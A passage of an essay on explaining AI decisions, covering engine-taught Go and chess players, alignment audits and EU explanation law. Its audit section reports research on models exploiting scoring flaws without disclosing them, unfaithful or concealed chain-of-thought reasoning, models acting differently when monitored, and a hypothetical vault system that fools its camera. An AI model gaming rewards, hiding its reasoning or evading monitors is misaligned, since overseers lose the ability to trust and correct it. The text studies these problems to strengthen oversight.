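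That is a good answer to "Why g5 rather than e3?", and it also covers when the idea would fail. But it explains only one move, and the concept is supposed to be whatever this puzzle shares with several others. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles share. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and may have learned something that nobody in the study could put into words.

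### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more people. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In the second game it played move 37, which it calculated a human would play only once in 10,000 times.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes two studies of what happened next. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional players' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine of the same type came out. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, after a total gain of about two percentage points. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Shin and colleagues compared professionals who had access to such an engine with others who were serving in the South Korean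 army and had no access. The players in the army did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the engines caused the improvement.

Anyone could copy AlphaGo's moves from the games published in 2016, but players improved only once they could run an engine on their own computers and see how it responded to different moves in their own positions. Woodward's account of explanation would predict this delay, since players can use an engine to test what would happen if they moved differently, which a game record doesn't allow. But very few games were available to copy in 2016, so a shortage of examples could explain the delay just as well.

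Some of the improvement probably came from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) cites a study that replayed three centuries of human games with an engine. The human moves matched the engine's more and more often, with a steep rise after 2017. The paper suggests that people copy the engine's solutions and keep using them. Copying is especially easy in the opening, where the same positions recur and a player can memorize the recommended replies.

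Copying doesn't account for everything. In another study, Shin and colleagues found that players also began to make more novel moves, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), which covers 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024, reports that engines have become standard teaching tools for serious players. A move that is new to human play can therefore come straight from an engine, so novelty is weaker evidence of understanding than it first appears.

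Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change that would be harder to copy. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. To do this, they had an engine predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. A position with many strong links scores high on what they call *tension*, and a player facing it can't settle one fight without affecting others.

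Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, with a peak in 2016–2019 close to the level of a strong engine. General improvement doesn't seem to be the reason, because stronger human players have less tension in their games than weaker ones. The engines in the sample tended to play further from the previous move and closer to the edge of the board, but professionals didn't adopt these simple habits and shifted slightly the other way.

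This fits the idea that players learned something general about leaving fights unresolved. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, and Go programs were then still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues note that early programs using Monte Carlo tree search appeared around that time, but have no evidence that professionals were learning from them. They also found that human errors accumulate as these positions get more complicated, while the engines' error rates stay low. So players may have learned that leaving fights unresolved is advantageous without fully learning how to handle the resulting positions.

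### Reasons that fail on similar positions

A player who has copied a pattern will often choose the same moves as one who understands the reason for it. They should differ in positions where the pattern seems to apply but doesn't work.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested explanations written by language models. They took 100 positions from master games and used the engine Stockfish to play on from the best move and from a weaker alternative. They showed a model four positions that followed the best move and four that followed the alternative, and asked it to state a property that only the first group had. They then tested this property on 24 new positions. Eight of these were near misses, which followed the best move but came after a later mistake had lost the advantage.

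In one example, the property "Black has a pawn on d6" perfectly separated the best-move positions from the alternatives. But the pawn was still on d6 in the near miss, so it can't have been what gave White the advantage. A property's score was its lowest accuracy across the best-move positions, the alternatives and the near misses. The eight models that Press and Golubev tested averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%. One of the strongest, Claude Fable 5, had the lowest average, and in one position its property was just that the white queen was on d1 and the black queen on a5.

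In Press and Golubev's own method, a model first proposes general properties, such as having a dangerous passed pawn. The method keeps those that are more common in 100,000 good positions than in 100,000 bad ones, then picks the ones that best fit the move. This raised the averages to between 17.4% and 29.6%. When they picked the best property from all eight models with hindsight, the average was 66%. Many of these moves therefore seem to have a better short reason than the one the method usually selects.

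Fifteen titled players also chose between explanations from the two methods. They preferred the new method's explanation 59.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so there may have been no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Even experts may therefore be poor judges of whether a stated reason will apply in other cases, which is a good argument for testing it directly.

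Nobody in that study had to learn anything from the explanations, and the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study never had to state a reason in advance. An experiment that required both could distinguish understanding from copying. One group of players would study engine solutions that all use the same idea, while a control group would study equally surprising but unrelated solutions. Before the test, everyone in the first group would write down what the idea achieves and what would make it fail. The test would mix new positions where the idea works with near misses where it doesn't. For the bishop puzzle, a near miss might be a position where the same queen sacrifice is available but Black's pawn has not moved to h6.

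Players who had copied a pattern would sacrifice the queen whether or not it worked, while players who understood the reason would sacrifice only where it worked, and what they had written beforehand would predict their choices. If players made the right choices but their written reasons didn't predict them, they would have gained a skill they couldn't explain, as fluent speakers of a language often can't state its grammar. To check whether the written reasons were useful by themselves, the researchers could give them to new players who had never seen the solutions.

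Queen against rook would be a good place to start, because the tablebase gives the correct result for every test position and there is already a reason that can be written down. Including two bishops against a knight would take little extra work, and someone might be able to state what Roycroft could not about that endgame.

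## What an alignment audit should demand

An *alignment audit* examines an AI system to find out what it aims at and whether it would act against the intentions of its developers or users. An auditor who approves a system without knowing the reasons for its decisions may approve something dangerous. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes audits, which happen before release, from monitoring a system in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditors therefore have to predict what a system will do in situations that haven't come up. The explanation "It searched, and this option scored best" helps them very little, even if it is true, because it leaves out what the score measured and how the option achieved it.

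### The diamond in the vault

Alignment researchers often discuss an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls the locks and alarms, and the owner checks on the diamond through a camera. During training, the developers reward the system whenever the camera shows a diamond.

One night a burglar breaks in, and the next morning the camera still shows a diamond. The system may have kept the burglar out, or it may have let the burglar take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. We could explain the image in either case by saying that a competent system aims to keep the camera showing a diamond. The owner can't use that explanation to find out whether the diamond was stolen.

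*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls explanations of this kind *telic* because they cite a purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. It contrasts them with causal-mechanistic explanations of the kind Salmon described. Telic explanations work well in daily life. A shopper expects to find bread on the shelves because competent staff have the job of stocking it. But the shopper already trusts the staff not to fill the shelves with plastic loaves, and an auditor can't assume the equivalent about the vault.

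The same problem arises if the system delegates, for example by hiring a guard. The explanation "the guard is competent and has orders to keep the diamond on camera" could be true whether the guard protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

An auditor who knows only the means could miss the danger. Suppose the system aims to keep the picture on the screen, and guarding the diamond gives a 99% chance of doing so, while using the photograph gives 97%. The system will guard the diamond, and nobody watching it will see anything wrong. If burglars then buy better tools and the chance from guarding it falls to 95%, the system will switch to the photograph. Knowing only the objective isn't enough either. A system that aims to keep the diamond in the vault might lock the cleaner in overnight as a precaution.

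In an explicit search, programmers write down the options, the objective and the scoring rule, so an auditor can read the objective in the code. An auditor can't do this with a trained network. The developers know that they rewarded the camera's picture of the diamond, but the network may pursue that picture, the diamond itself, or something else that happened to go along with both during training.

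### Asking the system for its reasons

The auditor could ask the system to explain its decision. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a *chain of thought*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does. If the vault system wrote "a photograph would be easier than stopping the burglar", the auditor would quickly have an answer. But the auditor can rely on the text only if it is a *faithful explanation*, an account that matches the process that produced the decision.

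*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three things someone might want to learn from written reasoning. Two of them are *influence* (why the model gave an answer) and *process* (what steps it took or what topics it considered). Researchers at Anthropic tested both in 2025.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum must end in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

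The school method correctly answers the merit question, why 95 is the right sum, but it is false as an answer to the choice question, why the model wrote 95. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. The school method is only behaviourally faithful.

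Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

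These results don't show that the models were hiding anything. A person may also take a hint without mentioning it, because it seems unimportant or because they didn't notice its effect. Either way, an auditor can't rule out that the camera affected the decision just because the chain of thought never mentions it.

A monitor may still be able to work out what a model is doing from incomplete reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, measures this by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

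The evidence from 2026 is mostly discouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AI Security Institute's tests of models before their release. It finds that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. One is models' need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

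Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to. OpenAI had earlier found leading models surprisingly bad at this and took it as good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. The Institute's tests suggest that this protection is weakening, although models still struggle to keep a topic out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and the Institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

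OpenAI's own tests also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to the official safety report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to detect when written reasoning stops being useful. It lists five conditions that must all hold, with an indicator for each. One is that the monitor catches harm, which it could fail to do if it is too weak or colludes with the model. If several indicators fail together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down.

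It seems sensible for auditors to request this, because they can then judge how far to rely on the reasoning. An incriminating chain of thought is strong evidence against a system, but an innocent one is only weak evidence in its favour, and is getting weaker.

### Proving what a network does

Another approach, called *mechanistic interpretability*, is to ignore what a trained network writes and reverse-engineer its workings into steps that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how far such an understanding can support a guarantee. They trained 151 very small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers are right 99.92% of the time.

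Each of these networks gives every number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, so a 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of a 40. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network combines its inputs by a kind of weighted average. If the network is right about simpler inputs such as (7, 50, 7, 30) and (12, 50, 12, 30), it must also be right about (7, 50, 12, 30), so the proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the rule about weights. They put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst about that group.

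| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Small numbers in one group | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The last column measures understanding by counting the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting what the proof assumes about its structure. A brute-force proof assumes nothing, so it leaves the most numbers to specify. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer, which supports the old idea that a short proof gives more insight than a long list of cases.

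But shorter proofs also guaranteed less. A proof must use the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained, even if that case is impossible. For example, one part of a network might add 10 to the score for input X and 0 for input Y, while another adds 0 for X and 10 for Y. The total is always 10, but a proof that treats the parts separately can guarantee only 0. These losses multiply across several parts. One of the short proofs, which used a crude method to bound the leftover errors, guaranteed just 0.0003% accuracy.

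The guarantee of 70.2% measures how much of the networks' success the explanation accounts for, and doesn't mean that they fail on the other 29.8% of inputs. It is therefore useful as a test of faithfulness. Some of the short proofs treat the weight as depending only on a number's size, which is nearly true of all the networks but closer to true for some. The guarantees were better for those networks, even when the proofs were equally long. An auditor who had only a plausible story about a network could turn it into a proof and see how much the proof guarantees.

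This is already hard for one-layer networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to verify the copying step, and their proofs led to no new insights about the networks. They suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer, and a proof can't simply assume that they don't.

### Estimates instead of proofs

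The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, concluded that proofs about large networks are not a realistic goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof demands too much, because it must rule out every way the parts of a network could combine to make the claim false. Mathematicians can't even prove that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, though nobody has found any reason to doubt it. ARC therefore works on *heuristic explanations*, which assume there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out. For the networks that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had, but they were not guarantees.

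ARC also has a way to measure how good an explanation is, called *surprise accounting*. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once someone knows the explanation. The unit is the bit, the surprise of guessing one coin toss correctly. ARC's example is a circuit of simple logical operations that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true".

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either result, so the total surprise is 256 bits. This is also the number of cases that a brute-force check would go through.
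2. The last operation is an "or", which gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Pointing this out costs 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), for a total of about 107 bits.
3. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so the circuit computes "X or not X". It takes 23 bits to describe this pattern, and then nothing surprising remains.

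A list of checked cases can also be a good enough explanation by this measure. If a network has simply memorized some facts, a table of those facts is enough unless another explanation has a lower total. ARC thus gives a fairly precise condition, missing from the philosophers' accounts, under which "we checked every case" explains a result.

An auditor mostly wants to know how often a system would do something terrible. Running the system on random inputs and counting the failures works badly when failures are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three things are true, each with a chance of one in a million. An auditor who knows from the system's structure that the three are independent can multiply their chances to get one in 10^18. This estimate takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe to turn up would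 take about 10^18.

ARC also objects that sampling shows only that some reason exists for a system's behaviour, not what the reason is. It wants *mechanistic* estimators, which work from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^20 possible inputs and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, until someone supplied a reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

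That would be a silly way to estimate how many people own umbrellas. The Center's defence is that training has shaped the network, unlike the rest of the world, to look good to people and possibly to fool them. A vault system that aimed for a picture of the diamond, rather than for the diamond's safety, might still guard the diamond in all hundred tests because tampering wasn't yet worthwhile, or because it could tell they were tests.

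One of ARC's estimators starts with the averages and correlations of a network's inputs and uses them to estimate the same quantities for each layer in turn, up to the output. By 2026 it could estimate the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling, but this result is an average over networks with random weights. For trained networks, ARC had reported only partial progress in 2025, on a two-layer network in which training changes just the second layer. That network is far simpler than a large language model.

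The method also needs a definition of "terrible". ARC plans to use a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, and accepts that a clever enough system might fool it. A detector that looked only at the vault's camera would be useless, even if ARC could accurately estimate how often it flags an output as catastrophic.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would be the best tool for the vault. If people understood why the camera normally shows a diamond, they could notice when it showed one for a different reason, such as a photograph placed in front of the lens. But the Center admits that nobody has turned "right for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly set the problem aside. Auditors can't yet demand such a test because nobody can say exactly what would count as passing it.

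### Whether there is an explanation to find

All this work assumes that trained networks have explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that does well on new data must have picked up some of the structure of the world, and that its internal steps already contain an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. They also conjecture that people can understand the methods such networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

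Based on its no-coincidence principle, ARC expects any surprising regularity in a network to have a reason. But it thinks the full explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use the explanation.

Doubters first point to facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model that reads "Barack" continues with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and the reasons for that lie in American history. It seems right to accept this as a brute fact. It would be dangerous to accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to" in the same way, because the good behavior could be deceptive. Nobody has a rule that separates the two cases.

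A second difficulty is that an explanation can include connections the network never learned. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning what connects them. Friedman and Kitcher would prefer an explanation that derives both facts from gravity, but it would be unfaithful to this network. A tool that looked for such connections could also use up all its computing time on physics before it reached anything that mattered for safety. ARC's answer is that the explanation only needs to cover what the network has learned, but it is hard to say precisely what that is.

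Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede some of this. Networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts, and how detailed an explanation should be depends on what people want to do with it. They also point out that mechanistic interpretability explains a model, but the system that acts in the world may include several models, a search engine and other tools.

An audit depends less than one might expect on whether people can read the explanation. If an algorithm could use an unreadable explanation to estimate the risk of catastrophe reliably, the auditor would be much like a mathematician who has a checked certificate but no insight. That would be enough to decide whether to release a system, provided the definition of catastrophe was right. The doubters' stronger point is that no such algorithm exists for any network in use, and auditors can't wait for one.

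### Five possible demands

Instead of a complete explanation, an auditor could ask for particular pieces of evidence. The table compares how feasible five of them are.

| Demand | Explicit search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Written in the program | Developers can say what they rewarded, but can't reliably read off what the network pursues |
| The options considered | Written in the program | No list exists, but developers can limit what the system is able to do |
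| The evaluation used | Written in the program, unless a trained network does the scoring | Researchers can trace parts of it |
| A check of completeness | A certificate, if the search was exhaustive | Proofs for tiny networks only |
| Tests that change the supposed reason | Change an input and run it again | Feasible, but noisy, and the system may recognize the test |

The list of options can help an auditor rule out actions without knowing the system's objective. If the vault system searched over twenty commands to locks and alarms, and none could affect the camera, the auditor could rule out the photograph. A language model has no such list, because it can write any text. But its developers can decide which tools it has access to, and an auditor can check that decision by ordinary means. A vault system with no tool that can reach the camera can't put a photograph in front of it, although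 it might persuade a guard to do so.

Many real systems are not transparent in how they evaluate options. AlphaZero's search is explicit, and an auditor could log every line of play it looked at. But a trained network produces the scores, so "this move scored best" leaves open why the network gave it that score. An auditor who hears that a system "uses search" should therefore ask what does the scoring.

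A completeness check has a narrower purpose, to establish whether the search missed a better option. For the roster, six prices are enough to establish this. For a partial search, the developers can at least report how much of the space the program covered and, for many scheduling problems, a limit on how much better the best option could be. The check hardly makes sense for a trained network that chooses without searching, like the chess network that undervalued an immediate checkmate.

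The remaining option is to change the supposed reason and check whether the behaviour changes, which applies Woodward's idea of an intervention to an audit. In the roster program, the auditor can enter a new cost and get a definite answer about whether the roster changes. The experiments with hints applied the same kind of test to language models. For the vault, the most informative test would be to remove the diamond while leaving the camera's picture unchanged. A system that aims to protect the diamond should then raise the alarm, while one that aims to preserve the picture has no reason to act. No amount of watching the system guard a real diamond can distinguish these two aims.

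Auditors can make such changes inside the network as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something, here the presence of the diamond:

- The pattern must carry the information, so that someone could tell from it whether the diamond is there.
- The network must use the information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
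- The pattern must be able to mislead the network. If researchers copy in the pattern from a scene with no diamond, the network should act as though the diamond has gone.

The second condition matters because a network can contain information that has little effect on what the network does, as with the chess concepts that researchers could read from a network's early layers. It would be a bad sign if the auditor found a pattern for "the picture is there" that met all three conditions, but no such pattern for "the diamond is there".

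These tests have weaknesses. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a change in its answer may have nothing to do with the change in the question. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides most of OpenAI's test sets and a method for filtering out cases where such noise dominates, which gives outside auditors a starting point. Systems that recognize a test are a harder problem. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. A system that aimed at the picture but suspected a test would raise the alarm when the diamond disappeared, just as an honest one would. Changes inside the network are harder for a system to notice than a staged burglary, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

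For an explicit search, auditors should demand all five, because the developers already have the first three and can produce the others with modest effort. (If the search was partial, the developers can't provide a certificate, but they can say that they don't have one.) For a trained network, auditors should insist on knowing what the developers rewarded, what the system is able to do, and how it responds when someone changes the supposed reason for a decision. They should treat the model's written reasoning as a source of leads. Demanding a full account of why the network decided as it did would probably be counterproductive, because nobody can provide one yet and a language model can always produce something that sounds like one.

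Many systems now combine a trained network with exhaustive search. A manager might ask an AI agent for a cheap and fair roster, and the agent might give a table of costs to an exhaustive search program. The program returns a roster with a certificate that no other roster is cheaper. The certificate is sound, but a trained network chose the costs and may have left out fairness. An auditor can check this without understanding the network by demanding a record of the exact problem the agent gave the program and comparing it with the manager's request. The auditor can then change the request, for instance by adding that A looks after a child during shift 2, and see whether the costs change too.

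## What explanation laws require now

Unlike an auditor, A usually can't enter a new cost and rerun the roster program, so A has to ask the employer. In the European Union, A may have a legal right to an answer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

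Lawyers disagreed for years about what this phrase means. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch rulings about taxi apps, recounts that Sandra Wachter and others argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. On their reading, a company had to describe in advance how its system works in general, but did not have to explain particular decisions. Others replied that people can't contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The EU's highest court has since sided with the second group.

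### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic behind its assessment. The firm had already told CK that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and it said that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

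An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had met its obligation, although it had disclosed nothing new. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the firm should tell her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data the firm had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
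- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to hand over the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check because, according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good.

The Court of Justice took a different approach from the expert, holding that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" and that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the firm from explaining. The Court's main reason, which Metikoš also attributes to Wachter's critics, is that people can make little use of their GDPR right to contest an automated decision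 if they don't know why it went against them.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. The Court says that if the firm's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the firm has to explain how it arrived at the real one. A company can't meet the requirement with a simpler or more flattering account of how it might have reached the same result. In the terms used for A's roster, the Court requires an answer to the choice question but doesn't require the company to show that its decision was the best one.

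The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court says that a company can't satisfy this requirement by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. It suggests that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, but it doesn't establish that such a counterfactual is always enough.

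Of the four views, the ruling is closest to the causal one. It requires an explanation of what actually produced the decision, and the Court's one concrete suggestion is to answer a what-if question. As in the pragmatic view, the person affected must be able to understand the explanation. The ruling gives little support to the fourth view, because the Court didn't adopt the expert's proposal for checking the explanation against other people's scores.

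### Why a complete search trace fails

The complete trace of an exhaustive search is a detailed description of every step, so under this ruling it isn't an explanation, even though it records exactly how the program reached its choice. With twenty workers, a list of every roster's total would be far too long for anyone to read. Cleverer methods produce much shorter records, but a worker couldn't learn much from those either.

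The Court objects to length and difficulty, so its objection might not apply to the list of six totals for three workers, which A can read in a minute. But the list alone would probably not be enough, because it doesn't show which personal data went into the costs. The 6 for A on shift 2 could depend on A's hourly pay, distance from work or record of sick leave, and A might have good grounds to object to one of these.

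"It came out cheapest" fails for the opposite reason. It is concise and names the principle the program applied, but it leaves out A's data. An answer that met the Court's test might state that the program chose the roster with the lowest total cost to the employer, that it used A's costs of 4, 6 and 9, and what those costs were based on. It could add that A would have got shift 1 if A's cost had been below 1 on that shift or above 9 on shift 2.

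A certificate that 15 is the minimum would also not be enough on its own. It would prove that the program made no mistake, but A could accept every line and still not know what to contest.

A would first have to show that the GDPR right applies. The costs are personal data because each describes an identifiable worker. It is less clear that one unwelcome shift affects A as seriously as a refused contract, though A would have a better case if the program kept giving A shifts that clash with looking after a child. The decision must also be fully automated. Metikoš notes that under European guidelines, a human check must be more than symbolic, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the result. A decision is therefore probably still fully automated if a manager approves every roster without reading it.

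### Secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains someone else's personal data.

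This part of the ruling is closest to the fourth view. The person affected may not get to see the protected material and may have to accept that a competent official has looked at it. But the official decides how much to disclose, and doesn't certify that the decision was correct.

For A, other people's data are a bigger obstacle than trade secrets. The most informative fact about the roster is that B would cost 5 more on shift 2 than on shift 1. That is B's personal data and could reveal something about B's pay or health. The right in Article 15(1)(h) concerns the use of A's own data, and the Court suggested varying the data in a case where the firm had scored one person separately. An employer could follow that suggestion by telling A only about A's costs, without disclosing that B's costs made the difference.

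Even if the manager tells A only that the total would rise by 3 with A on shift 1, this could reveal B's change in cost. A is entitled to know A's own costs, so A knows that moving to shift 1 would lower them by 2. If A also realizes that B is the only other person who would move, A can work out that B's cost must rise by 5. With twenty workers, a single total would reveal much less about any one of them. The Court says that companies should, where possible, choose a way of communicating that doesn't infringe other people's rights, but that they can't use those rights as a reason to tell the person nothing.

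### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right leaves a gap where a person makes the final decision with a system's help. Metikoš complained in 2023 that the EU's draft AI Act would not fill this gap because it gave affected people no right to an explanation. Legislators added one, Article 86, before they passed the Act in 2024. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

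The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. A's roster might qualify if the costs reflected how fast or reliably each person works, but probably not if they reflected only standard rates of pay.

The roster program may not even be an AI system under the Act, whose definition depends on whether a system can infer how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give a chess program based on minimax as an example of software outside the definition. The guidelines aren't binding, but they suggest that a plain exhaustive search could fall outside Article 86. An employer who used a language model to estimate the costs for the search program would find it much harder to say that no AI system was involved.

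The starting date is also uncertain. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on that description the right to an explanation started on time. But the first postponed section contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and that A therefore cannot invoke Article 86 before December 2027.

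The omnibus did not weaken the right that CK won. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), its change to the data-protection rules extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself, including the article on automated decisions, in a separate bill in November 2025.

Article 86 is also closest to the causal view, but it requires less detail than the Court did. "The system ranked the rosters by cost and the manager adopted the first" accurately describes the system's role. Article 86 doesn't specify whether B's costs are among the "main elements", and no one can answer that without some idea of what A wants to know.

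### Rides and shifts

Courts in the Netherlands have already dealt with a decision very like A's. A group of London drivers, supported by their union, asked the taxi apps Uber and Ola how their systems worked, including how Uber decides which driver gets which passenger. According to a case summary by ComplyCloud, a compliance company, Uber's system collects the nearest drivers and passengers into a batch and determines the optimal match within it. This is the shift problem with passengers in place of shifts. A driver can lose a ride to a driver further away because that gives a better result for the whole batch.

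In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests. It required the companies to disclose the factors their systems took into account and the weight of each "at an aggregated level", and said the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The companies argued that they had trade secrets to protect, but the court found it disproportionate to withhold everything when they could have disclosed part. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that Uber failed to comply for two drivers it had dismissed automatically. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

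Factors and weights suit a credit score better than a roster. In A's case, every cost counts equally in the total, so a literal answer would be that all the factors have the same weight. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK that answer, and for the roster it would be true. But A would learn nothing from it, because a cost's effect on A's shift depends on how close the other rosters are in total cost. Raising B's cost on shift 2 from 8 to 20 changes nothing, while lowering it to 4 moves A to shift 1. The court's other requirement, that the driver can understand the reasons, is more useful here and brings the ruling close to the causal view.

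The Amsterdam court applied the right only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticizes this and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a partly automated decision.

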